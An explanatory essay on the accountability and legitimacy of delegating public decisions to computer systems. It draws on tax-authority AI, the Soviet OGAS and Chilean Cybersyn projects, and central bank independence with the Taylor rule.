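# Why governments and the public distrust autonomous AI decisions: technical competence and democratic accountability

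## What it means to delegate a public decision and to answer for it

Public authorities use computer systems to assess taxes, check benefit claims and choose whom to audit. In some offices the system's output takes effect immediately, while in others an official reads it before deciding. These systems are common. Daly (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, cites an OECD survey in which around 52 of 58 tax administrations used AI to find hidden assets and identify new risks.

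Governments often refuse to let a system decide, or withdraw one that already does, sometimes even when its decisions are at least as good as an official's. This reluctance goes back at least to Soviet plans of the 1960s for managing an economy by computer, and it has returned with the AI agents of 2026. One explanation is that people doubt the system's technical competence. Another is that they doubt anyone will have to answer for its mistakes, which is a political concern. It matters which doubt is behind the reluctance, because better software might resolve the technical one but not the political one.

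### From voters to officials and back

To delegate is to give another person, body or system the power to make a decision that one is legally entitled to make. In a parliamentary democracy, even a small public decision depends on several delegations. Voters give their representatives the power to make laws, representatives leave most executive power to ministers, and ministers leave the daily work to civil servants and agencies. The law usually gives those civil servants some discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes.

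Accountability runs in the opposite direction from delegation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes how officials answer to their minister, the minister to parliament, and the representatives to voters at election time. Voters only demand answers, the officials at the bottom of the chain only owe them, and everyone in between does both. Within this chain, elected oversight is the power of the voters' representatives to question, correct or end the way an office makes its decisions.

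Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough for a researcher to check whether it exists in a given case. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an official and a court. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars dispute whether consequences belong in the definition, but Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. On this view, an agency that publishes its source code has been transparent, which helps, but has not yet been held to account.

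He also distinguishes accountability from control. A minister who issues an order or cuts a budget controls an agency without asking it to justify anything. Someone who switches off a computer likewise controls it without asking for a justification.

### One refusal, decided twice

In an invented case, the law denies housing benefit to anyone with savings above €10,000. A woman applies with €14,000 in her account, but €6,000 of it belongs to her father, whose bills she pays.

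Suppose an official refuses the claim. He has to write a letter explaining why, citing the rule and the balance. A tribunal can ask him why he counted the father's money as the claimant's. If it finds that he misread the law, it can overturn the decision, and he may be reprimanded or retrained. If he has refused hundreds of similar claims, a member of parliament can raise the matter with the minister. None of this guarantees a right answer, and plenty of claimants never appeal, but at each step someone has to justify the decision and may suffer consequences for it.

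When a system refuses a claim, whether anyone can trace the reason depends on the type of system. In a fixed-rule program, people write every rule in advance, such as refusing a claim if the balance exceeds €10,000. Anyone who can read the rules can trace an output back to its cause. A learning system uses patterns that software has extracted from data, such as thousands of old claims, to estimate something about a new claim, such as the probability of fraud. Nobody wrote those patterns, and with some methods even the developers cannot say how a given input led to a given output. Daly gives examples of both types from tax offices. Canada's revenue agency uses a rule-based questionnaire to decide which AI projects to pursue, and France applies a learning system to aerial photographs to find buildings whose size does not match the tax records.

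Systems also differ in how much they decide. An automated decision takes effect without an official considering the individual case. In decision support, the system scores, ranks or recommends, and an official makes the decision. We can infer little about a system's power from its technology, because a crude program can decide alone while a very sophisticated model only advises. Advisory systems can still play a large role. Daly reports an estimate that a data-matching system called CONNECT prompts 90 per cent of the investigations opened by HMRC, Britain's tax authority.

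If a fixed-rule program refuses the woman automatically, the letter can still explain the decision fairly well by giving the same rule and the same balance. Questioning is harder, because the program cannot tell the tribunal why nobody considered who owned the money. That question passes to whoever turned the statute into code, who may be an analyst who left two years ago and worked to a supplier's specification that a manager approved without reading closely. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and he describes the conduct of large organisations as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The tribunal can still judge the refusal unlawful, but it cannot usefully impose a consequence on the program, which loses nothing when an engineer alters it or switches it off.

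Someone can usually still answer for the decision. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands: treat the organisation as the actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or hold each individual answerable for their own contribution. The program weakens the last of these most. The woman can still take the agency to court, and parliament can still summon the minister. An accountability gap opens only when a public decision harms someone and no person or body has to answer for it. Whether that happens depends on the law at least as much as on the software. Finland, for instance, makes officials answer for automated tax decisions.

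Learning systems make it harder to say who should answer for a decision. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does, which assumes that they can foresee its behaviour. He argued that a machine that keeps changing its own rules while in use breaks this assumption, so blaming its operator would be unjust, and there may be nobody else to blame. Society could live with this gap in responsibility or give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic. He told The Irish Times (2023) that no solution had won acceptance and that the gap was widening.

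Matthias's argument is about blame, though, and blame requires control in a way that accountability does not. Ministers resign over errors they could not have foreseen. A legislature can likewise make an agency answer for a model whose behavior nobody there can predict, because the agency chose to use it. A model that an agency trains once and then leaves unchanged is also easier to test than the self-altering machines Matthias had in mind. The difficulty of explaining a model's decisions is harder to overcome. A forum has to establish the facts and work out what caused what before it can judge anything, a point that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes from the political scientist Johan Olsen. If a model refuses the woman because her account resembles those of people who hid income, the tribunal may never learn which resemblance led to the refusal.

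### Three grounds for accepting a decision

Accountability is one of several reasons people may accept a decision that goes against them. Political scientists classify these reasons using terms from the study of the European Union. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a decision has because people had a say in it, from output legitimacy, which it has because the result is good. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure between input and output works, is open, and is run by people who answer for it and listen to those it affects.

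In the invented case, the €10,000 limit has input legitimacy if an elected parliament set it. The scheme has output legitimacy if the money reaches people who need it. Throughput legitimacy concerns how the office treated this woman, including whether it let her speak about her father's money before it refused her.

Schmidt argues that the three kinds of legitimacy do not compensate for one another equally. Good results can sometimes make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results. Good procedure does not make up for bad results, but oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased procedure can undermine acceptance however good the results are and however many people took part. In a later essay, *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she again called procedure, or "throughput", indispensable but no substitute for the other two. She was writing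 about EU institutions and arguing mostly from theory, so for benefit offices this is a hypothesis. If it holds there, a government that defends a system by publishing its accuracy has addressed only the doubts about its results.

### Being right and being in charge

Could accuracy ever be enough? The idea that it could is the core of technocracy, which means rule by people or systems chosen for technical competence rather than by election. Philosophers discuss a close relative under the name epistocracy, rule by those who know. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for it roughly like this:

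1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows those answers.
3. If there are true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats attack the first step or the second, by saying that politics is a matter of taste or that knowledge is evenly spread. The American philosopher David Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive and attacks the third step instead. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens never consented to their government.

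Giving experts power because of their expertise requires a principle that connects the two. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, printed as Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), David Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If it were sound, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. Hardly anyone accepts that, and the argument is no better for economists. Estlund's own test is that a claim to rule must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. He conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know best and the rest would pass. Critics reply that the test is too strict, since some reasonable people also object to democracy.

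Estlund's argument about people also applies to machines. Suppose trials show that an automated benefits system makes fewer mistakes than officials do. An office that follows its outputs will then make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't give the system, the department that runs it or the company that sold it the authority to decide. Someone who already holds that authority has to delegate it and be in a position to answer for doing so.

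Estlund's argument that expertise alone doesn't confer authority still leaves a legislature free to delegate. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), a follow-up to the same debate, he agreed that majorities boss people too and said that some bosses are legitimate. He also thinks accuracy matters. A coin flip gives everyone an equal chance, but nobody would accept laws made that way. A jury's verdict binds us even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. By the same reasoning, there would be a serious objection to using a system that performed worse than officials, even if parliament had approved it.

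Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that even if Estlund has a good defence of direct democracy, it does not automatically cover representative democracy. This matters here because the woman in the example never had a direct say over housing benefit. She was already subject to an official she did not choose, so the realistic comparison is between delegating the decision to an official and delegating it to an AI system.

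The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not hold power over others. He does not claim that experts are entitled to rule. A similar argument may be the best one for replacing careless officials. It gives a reason to take the decision away from them but leaves open who should make it instead.

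The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. People can generally agree on who is more accurate at judging whether a balance exceeds €10,000. An optimising system, however, needs an objective function, the formula that defines what counts as a better result. Someone has to choose how much a shorter waiting time is worth against a wrongful refusal, and that is a moral choice even if it looks technical in code. Estlund made a similar point against Caplan's economists, arguing that political decisions are usually moral ones too and that education does not clearly make people better at moral decisions.

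Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, builds directly on Estlund. He sets aside the usual concerns about privacy and asks whether algocracy, his word for government by algorithm, undermines the legitimacy of public decisions. He worries that citizens may be subject to decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow, and which they therefore cannot take part in or contest. He considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, but expects neither to succeed without risking other things we value, a conclusion he calls somewhat pessimistic.

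How widely this worry applies depends on why citizens cannot follow the decision. Daly uses the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes: the authority keeps the method secret, its staff do not understand it, or the model is too complex even for experts. Only the third comes from the technology. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, some officials could not explain to parents how the system had reached its results. Training would have helped them do so. A fixed-rule program need not raise Danaher's problem at all if the authority publishes the rules.

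### The case for delegation

Daly, who teaches tax law at King's College London, objects to the way critics of automated decisions often compare a real system with an ideal official. He accepts that the risks other lawyers describe are real, but argues that they have neglected how AI could serve the rule of law, the ideal that officials act only as the law authorises and that people can know in advance how the law applies to them.

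Consistency is the simplest of them. Two officials may treat the father's €6,000 differently, whereas a fixed-rule program treats every claimant alike. It also repeats any mistake for every claimant, which is worse than one official's mistake but much easier to find. Daly calls the goal congruence between the law as written and the law as applied. His main evidence is that Britain's tax gap, the share of tax due that goes unpaid, fell from 7.5 per cent in 2005–06 to 4.7 per cent in 2018–19, a period in which HMRC introduced CONNECT. How much CONNECT contributed is a guess, because HMRC has not commented on it in detail.

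The evidence on speed is more direct. China's use of AI to review simple tax returns cut officials' workload by 90 per cent, and a Spanish chatbot for VAT questions reduced email traffic by the same proportion. Delay harms someone waiting for rent money, but faster administration does not automatically benefit the citizen. Daly argues that quicker analysis would justify shorter limits on how far back a tax authority may investigate. None of the four countries he studied had shortened them, and Germany lengthened its limit for suspected fraud in 2020.

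A program can't be bribed and has no relatives to favor. Where petty corruption is common, this could outweigh everything else, and by Schmidt's reasoning it would repair the kind of procedure that most damages public acceptance. However, people can still bribe those who write the rules, enter the data or award the contract. There are fewer of them, so they are easier to watch, but each is also worth a larger bribe.

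Daly thinks taxpayers would be better placed to challenge decisions than they are now if authorities using learning systems attached an explanation to every decision from the start. An official's letter may not give his real motive, which he may not know himself, and a court can only reconstruct it afterwards from documents and cross-examination. Explanation methods for learning systems also reconstruct reasons rather than reveal the "true" one, for example by changing one input at a time to see whether the output changes. Brazil's customs service already uses a system that gives reasons for the risks it flags. Daly's argument seems fair for decisions about whom to inspect, but he reports a consensus among scholars against using opaque learning models for decisions that directly determine someone's rights.

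Daly acknowledges that a predictive model will always produce some errors, and that a tax authority will tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cheats. These errors matter because of what happens to the people wrongly flagged. In Poland, a high score for VAT fraud could lead to a firm's bank account being frozen for 72 hours, extendable to three months. The Dutch model used nationality as an input, and may have learned to give it more weight from the actions of officials who were responding to the model's own earlier scores. Daly's remedy is human review before any penalty, in which a person checks what the system proposes or has decided and may change or reject it. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether reviewers catch the errors.

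The countries he compares also differ on whether parliament has to agree first. Germany's tax code expressly permits fully automated assessments. In Britain, a tribunal held in 2019 that a law referring to an "officer" already allowed a computer to act, and parliament only put this into statute the following year. Slovakia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, ruled in 2021 against using an algorithm to score taxpayers from cash-register data. It did so without needing to find the scores inaccurate, because the legislature had approved collecting the data but not using it this way.

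Any case of delegation to a machine therefore raises at least these questions:

- Were the outputs sound, by what measure, and who chose the measure?
- Who had to answer questions about a decision, and what could happen to them if the answers were bad?
- Who could stop the system, and did elected representatives have that power in practice or only on paper?
- Who objected, and was the objection to the machine, to the people who built and ran it, or to the loss of control?

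## Soviet and Chilean plans to manage the economy by computer, 1962–1973

In the 1960s and early 1970s, engineers in two socialist countries tried to use computer networks to manage a national economy. The Soviet project, OGAS (the Russian abbreviation for the All-State Automated System), would have linked factories, ministries and planners across the country. Officials reviewed it for eight years and then accepted only part of it. Chile's Project Cybersyn was much smaller. It covered only firms the state had taken over, and engineers built much of it in under two years. The elected government of Salvador Allende sponsored the project, which ended when the army overthrew him in September 1973.

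In both projects, people wrote all the formulas and officials or managers would have made nearly all the decisions, so neither was AI in today's sense. Resistance could have come from doubt about the technology, rivalry between the institutions that would have to share it, or fear of an unaccountable central power. The two histories differ enough to help distinguish these explanations.

### Glushkov's network

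Soviet planners had very little computing power for deciding what thousands of enterprises should produce. In the early 1960s the planning and statistics offices still used mechanical calculators from 1939, according to Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who designed OGAS. He directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies.

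Glushkov dictated a detailed account of the design and what happened to it to his daughter while he was in hospital in January 1982, less than three weeks before he died. His colleague Malinovsky (2010) prints it at length in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. The account is bitter and blames many people, so it is most reliable where historians agree with it.

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's computer centre, proposed a single network for the armed forces and the civilian economy in a report that also criticised the ministry for neglecting computers. The Party expelled him, and he lost his job. Wikipedia's *OGAS* article attributes the proposal's rejection to military officials who did not want to share information with civilian planners, while Malinovsky blames officials who expected to lose power.

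Glushkov had better protection, at least at first. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister and later prime minister, told him to start work on a computerised control system for the economy. As chairman of a government commission, Glushkov could question any minister, or sit in a corner and watch him make decisions. He visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone. The network he designed had three levels:

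- About 20,000 local centres, some in large enterprises and ministries and others serving groups of small enterprises, would process economic data.
- Between one and two hundred larger centres in industrial cities would exchange the data over high-capacity lines.
- A computing centre in Moscow would sit at the top.

Under Glushkov's plan, users could retrieve information from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check. A planner in Moscow could in principle look up a factory's figures without asking the ministry in charge of it. The economist Vasily Nemchinov, by contrast, wanted separate computing centres in a few big cities, where economists would bring their problems and collect the results.

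Glushkov designed mathematical models of the economy to go with the network. In his CIRSD essay *The Soviet InterNyet*, the historian Benjamin Peters explains that the state plan would still have settled economic decisions, with computer models to speed up the work. OGAS would therefore have been a decision-support system on an enormous scale. The models would have worked out the consequences of a plan, and the leadership would presumably have chosen the objective function, since it set the plan's goals.

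Nobody can check the details of the economic part of Glushkov's proposal. The commission removed it, officials burned it because it was secret, and his institute could not reconstruct it. Glushkov had also proposed electronic money, which could have let the state record ordinary purchases. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, advised him to leave this out because it would only stir up controversy.

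### Eight years of review

The commission included people whose offices the network would change, among them Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration. He argued that Lenin himself had started the office and that it was doing its job well. Glushkov thought this was demagogy, but the argument helped persuade Kosygin that the existing statistics were good enough. In November 1964 the government gave the project to Starovsky's office to rework.

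The office spent two years on it. Its staff counted the documents arriving at two remote regional offices, in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, and calculated that a computer would have to run at 2,000 operations a second to process them. The estimate covered mechanising the existing paperwork and left out planning. Another commission rejected the result, and the project went to Gosplan, the state planning agency. Gosplan kept it until 1968 and then drafted a decree that let each ministry build its own system, on the theory that the systems would eventually merge into one.

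Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT, reaches a similar view from other sources. In *InterNyet* (2008), he follows the proposals as agencies circulated, debated and revised them. In a later essay for Baltic Worlds, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), he concludes that endless reviews and reorganisations slowed the reform and eventually stopped it. An agency that disliked the project could ask for another draft instead of arguing against it in public.

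The American ARPANET, a research network that began operating in 1969 and later became the internet, revived the Soviet leadership's interest. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the Politburo, the committee of Party leaders that governed the country. Kirilenko set up another commission, although Glushkov had begged him not to. It proposed a new state committee to modernise government administration, with a scientific centre of ten to fifteen institutes. By Glushkov's account, every member agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

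The Politburo took up the proposal on 1 October 1970, in Stalin's former office. According to the New East Digital Archive, Party leader Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised their backing, but Brezhnev was in Baku for an anniversary and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned on music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before it thought about a national system.

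The Politburo then adopted a counterproposal that reduced the new committee to a department of an existing one and kept the network of computing centres but dropped the economic models. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, wondered aloud whether they were making a mistake.

The meeting left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to Peters, as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. Glushkov thought this left hardware without suitable software. A few weeks later Kirilenko offered him a senior post in charge of what remained, and he refused.

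### What each institution stood to lose

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. He argues that the United States, by contrast, built ARPANET through well-managed state subsidies and collaboration.

The Central Statistical Administration had the most obvious reason to resist. It collected the figures the government relied on, and Glushkov wanted to make them available without going through the agency. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* reports that both this agency and Gosplan feared losing influence. Gosplan's position is less clear, because its staff had helped Glushkov study the planning process and its first deputy head had been especially useful to him. They may have welcomed computers in their own offices but disliked a system run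 by someone else.

Garbuzov had a selfish reason to object, but as finance minister he also had a reasonable one, which was the plan's cost. Glushkov estimated it at 20 billion roubles over three five-year periods and told Kosygin that the work would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He promised at least 100 billion roubles in return, but that was his own forecast. Some economists told Kosygin that their economic reform would cost only the paper for the decree.

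The hen story does not deal with costs, however. Two years later, Glushkov heard second-hand that Garbuzov had also privately warned Kosygin that the Party's Central Committee would use the new state committee to monitor the decisions of Kosygin and his ministers. If that is true, the project lost its original patron because of the warning. The account makes Glushkov look good, but it fits the rest of the record.

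The Soviet armed forces wanted to protect their funding. In the mid-1960s, economists tried to persuade the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. According to Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds, the ministry's leaders replied that they already got all the money they asked for, and added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

The industrial ministries wanted to keep their information and their power to decide. The best evidence comes from the 1970s, when the government promoted computers on a large scale. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms, each of which built its own information system that could not exchange data with the others. Glushkov had met the same attitude when his institute tried to spread a standard system for factories, since ministries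 that already had their own did not want to change. Ministry officials bought many computers, provided that nobody outside their ministry could see the data.

A working OGAS could have made Soviet officials more accountable, whereas the usual worry about automation is that it makes officials less so. Ministries were supposed to answer to the government, but they also supplied most of the information about their own performance, and Nautilus describes how lower-level officials distorted it to make results look better. OGAS would have let the government compare ministries' claims with their factories' records. Some officials may have resisted it for that reason.

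### How Cybersyn raised an alarm

Chile's project began in July 1971, when Fernando Flores, a young engineer in Allende's administration, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The historian Eden Medina (2012) recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that Flores told Beer he could now apply such ideas on a national scale. The government was taking over firms quickly and needed a way to run them. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina (2006) describes the project's purpose as regulating these firms and managing the transition from capitalism to socialism.

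The project needed the president's support. Beer and a small Chilean team worked frantically for ten days on a plan to show Allende, Medina writes. Beer's design worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers modelled each plant as a flow of materials and chose a few points where trouble would matter most.
2. The plant sent figures for those points to Santiago every day by telex, a network of teleprinters that carried typed messages. The figures covered things like raw materials, output and absent workers.
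3. A computer converted the figures into ratios and compared them with the plant's recent record. A statistical program estimated whether an unusual value was a chance fluctuation or the start of a real change.
4. If the change looked real, the plant's managers received an alert and had a fixed time to solve the problem themselves.
5. If they failed, the alert moved up to the committee for that sector of industry, and from there, if necessary, to higher levels of the state development corporation.

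The ratios came from three quantities. Beer used "actuality" for what a plant achieves now, "capability" for what it could achieve now with the resources it has, and "potentiality" for what it could achieve if someone removed its constraints, for example by investing in it. He then defined:

- productivity = actuality ÷ capability
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- performance = productivity × latency

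A hypothetical cement works makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80, and could make 100 with a new kiln. Its productivity is 0.75 (60/80), its latency 0.8 (80/100) and its performance 0.6 (60/100). The manager would need to deal with a sudden fall in productivity that week, while the government might consider buying the kiln if latency were low.

The software controlled only who was told about a problem and when; it didn't set output or move workers. This still gave it some power, because a manager could not stop an alert from reaching his superiors once his time had run out. Beer's time limit protected the plants by giving the people closest to a problem the first chance to fix it, and it spared senior officials a flood of reports. But the figures went to a computer in Santiago every day, so the protection depended on officials there not looking at them early.

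### The strike and the newspapers

The telex lines were useful before the rest of the system was ready. In October 1972 truck owners who opposed the government stopped work, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts stopped. Officials used the telex network to find out which places were short of supplies, which roads were open and where to find trucks that were still running.

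The telexes helped the government keep essential goods moving, but we can learn little from this about Beer's alerts, because people were typing the questions and other people were answering them. Any fast communications network might have served as well. The telexes also did not end the strike, which ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

The strike also gave the opposition a reason to dislike the network, because the network had helped the government withstand the protest. The project received wider publicity in early 1973, much of it hostile. In January, the British press reported that a computer was running Chile. Critics in both countries described the project as a tool of central control, and a Chilean opposition magazine told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. Beer replied that he had designed the system to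 preserve the factories' freedom.

The reports greatly exaggerated what Cybersyn could do. Chile never completely implemented it, according to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011). On 11 September 1973 the armed forces attacked the presidential palace, and Allende died that afternoon. The coup ended both his government and the computer project it had sponsored (Medina, *Project Cybersyn*).

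### Doubt, rivalry or fear of control?

There were good technical reasons to doubt OGAS. Glushkov wanted 20,000 local centres, but all of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the concept of a national management system got its first computer in 1967. The machine was slow and unreliable, and the institute had no building of its own, so it had to put the computer in a local high school. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist who sat on a White House panel on Soviet cybernetics, thought nobody had worked out how to make good use of the economic data the Soviets were already collecting.

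Smaller systems did work. Glushkov's institute took two years to install one in a television factory in Lvov. But a national system would have relied on figures from people with reasons to falsify them, and a faster network would not have corrected those figures. Nautilus reports that the documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, despite the ministries' new computers. The second figure is hard to take literally, since it means about eight documents a day per person. Even a much smaller increase would suggest that computers alone did little for Soviet planning.

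Rivalry explains the Politburo's decision better than technical doubt does. If the leaders had doubted the machines, we would expect them to cut the computing centres, but they kept those and cut the committee that would have had authority over the ministries. They also cut the economic models, and a sceptic like Arrow might have agreed with that, so doubt may have played some part. Rivalry also helps explain the long reviews, the refusal to share the military network and the incompatible systems of the 1970s. Peters and Gerovitch both support this explanation, but Peters mainly blames unrestrained competition between institutions, while Gerovitch stresses the threat to the established hierarchy. Gerovitch also points out that ARPANET had the modest goal of sharing computers between research groups, whereas the Soviet planners wanted to reform the whole economy.

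There is much less evidence that the Soviet public feared OGAS. The plans were secret in the 1960s, and according to Glushkov, OGAS first appeared in print in the proceedings of the 1971 Party congress. The country had no competitive elections, so citizens could not have stopped it. Some liberal economists objected to so much central control. Glushkov recalled that The Guardian described the network as part of a KGB plot to keep track of what citizens thought, but that article appeared too late to influence the Politburo. The people who feared a new central power in 1970 were ministers worried for themselves. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch's remark that the reformers relied on a tool "whose uses the government itself defined".

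Rivalry between agencies probably mattered less in Chile than in the Soviet Union, because Cybersyn served a single group of state-owned firms and had the president's support. Its builders did not first have to persuade a finance ministry and a statistical office to give up part of their work. Technical doubt doesn't explain the press criticism either, since the critics thought the system was more powerful than it was. American intelligence had also overestimated the Soviet project. In 1964 a CIA report said that architects were drawing up plans for a computing centre in Moscow, while the institute responsible was working in a few crowded rooms.

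That leaves fear of central control as the best explanation of the Chilean criticism, though this fear is hard to separate from opposition to Allende. People who thought he was taking over the economy were unlikely to welcome a network that helped him run it. Elected governments have accepted powerful expert bodies, such as central banks, but Cybersyn was a tool of the government and lacked the independence that might have reassured opponents.

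Allende's government was accountable for this control. He had won an election, his opponents had a majority in Congress, and the press was free to attack the project. Chileans voted in congressional elections in March 1973, within weeks of the bad publicity. Beer's time limits were a weaker safeguard than any of these, because whoever ran the computer could have shortened them. After the coup, Chileans could not have voted the new rulers out for misusing the network, but the rulers ended the project.

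## Central banks: expert power that elected governments accept and contest

Central banks have the independence from government that Cybersyn lacked. They set the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow for very short periods, and that rate affects mortgages, business loans, prices and jobs. Voters do not elect anyone at the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the euro area. Governments designed them this way, so they are probably the clearest case of democracies deliberately giving experts a large economic power. Economists have also written a formula for setting the interest rate, which makes central banking the closest precedent for giving such a power to a machine.

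### Why politicians give up interest rates

One defence of this arrangement is that economists understand money better than politicians do. Estlund's reply, that being correct does not make anyone boss, applies directly to that defence. The argument that persuaded many economists does not require the experts to know more than the minister. It is that a politician who controls interest rates cannot make a promise about inflation that people will believe. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set this out in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The problem is called time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce stops being the best policy to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. It works like this:

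1. The government announces that inflation will be low next year.
2. Unions and firms agree on wages for the year, based on the inflation they expect.
3. The government can now gain by breaking its promise. If it cuts interest rates, prices rise faster than wages, labour becomes cheaper, and firms hire more people for a while.
4. Unions and firms see this coming, so they agree on higher wages at the start.
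5. The government must then either allow the inflation that everyone expects or keep prices down and cause unemployment, because wages are now too high. It allows the inflation.

The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the argument into a mathematical model in 1983. In a simplified version, the government's loss is ½x² − 3(x − e), where x is inflation in percentage points above the target, e is what people expected x to be, and 3 is an invented weight for how much the government values the jobs that surprise inflation creates.

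If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its word, its loss is 0. If it instead lets inflation rise to 3, its loss is −4.5, a gain, so it breaks its word. People know this and expect inflation of 3. The government then loses 4.5 if it allows 3 and 9 if it holds inflation at 0, so it allows 3 and ends up 4.5 worse off than if it could have bound itself to 0. Better forecasts would not help, because nobody is badly informed.

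Delegation is meant to remove the temptation in the third step. Officials who never face an election, and whom the government cannot dismiss for keeping interest rates high, have less reason to break the promise. American politicians acted on a rougher version of this idea long before economists formalised it. The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress then chose to "tie its own hands" by giving a separate bank the power to create money. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the bank that followed because he thought they could resist the temptations of the moment.

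Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly lower growth or employment. This correlation is some evidence that independence helps control inflation, but the economist Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups dislike inflation are more likely both to create an independent central bank and to keep inflation low. If so, the bank's legal status would explain less of the difference in inflation than it seems to.

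### What keeps central bankers answerable

In Bovens's terms, a legislature that sets up an independent central bank gives up most of its control but keeps a good deal of accountability. That accountability starts with a goal written into law. Congress told the Fed to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but did not say how much unemployment to accept to bring inflation down, and the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target, which leaves less to the experts. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in a public letter to the minister.

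Elected politicians also choose the experts. The president nominates the Fed's seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered 14-year terms, so one president cannot normally replace most of them quickly. The committee that sets interest rates also includes heads of the Fed's regional banks, whom the president does not appoint.

Once in office, central bankers have to explain their decisions. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and its monetary policy committee publishes a statement after each meeting and minutes three weeks later. Janet Yellen, then the chair, pointed out in a letter to congressional leaders that an independent firm audits the Fed's accounts every year, and that the Fed publishes its balance sheet weekly and details of individual transactions after two years (Yellen, 2015).

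The weak point in the Fed's accountability is that governors face few consequences for bad decisions. Short of impeachment, Congress cannot dismiss a governor, and the president can do so only "for cause", which does not include disagreeing about interest rates. A governor who makes a bad decision may face a hostile hearing or fail to win another term. Congress can also change the law. President Andrew Jackson showed how far politicians can go in 1832, when he vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, a forerunner of the Fed, saying that it would make the rich richer. Voters knew about the veto and easily re-elected him, though the Supreme Court's majority partly blames him for the financial panics of the next 75 years.

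The ECB is much less likely than the Federal Reserve to have its powers changed by a new law. A European treaty guarantees its independence, and every member state would have to agree to amend that treaty. Germany's parliament can't change the ECB's powers on its own, as the US Congress can with the Federal Reserve, and this is part of the reason German citizens took their complaints about the ECB to court.

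### A formula for the interest rate

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, published a formula for the Fed's main interest rate:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

- i is the interest rate, in per cent.
- π is inflation over the past year, in per cent.
- y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain.
- The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target.
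- The final 2 is Taylor's assumption about the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, when the economy is in balance.

If inflation is 4 per cent and there is no output gap, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7 per cent. If inflation were on target at 2 per cent, the rate would be 4 per cent. Two extra points of inflation raise the rate by three, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, and spending slows. Taylor showed that the formula matched the Fed's decisions between 1987 and 1992 fairly closely, although the Fed was not following it.

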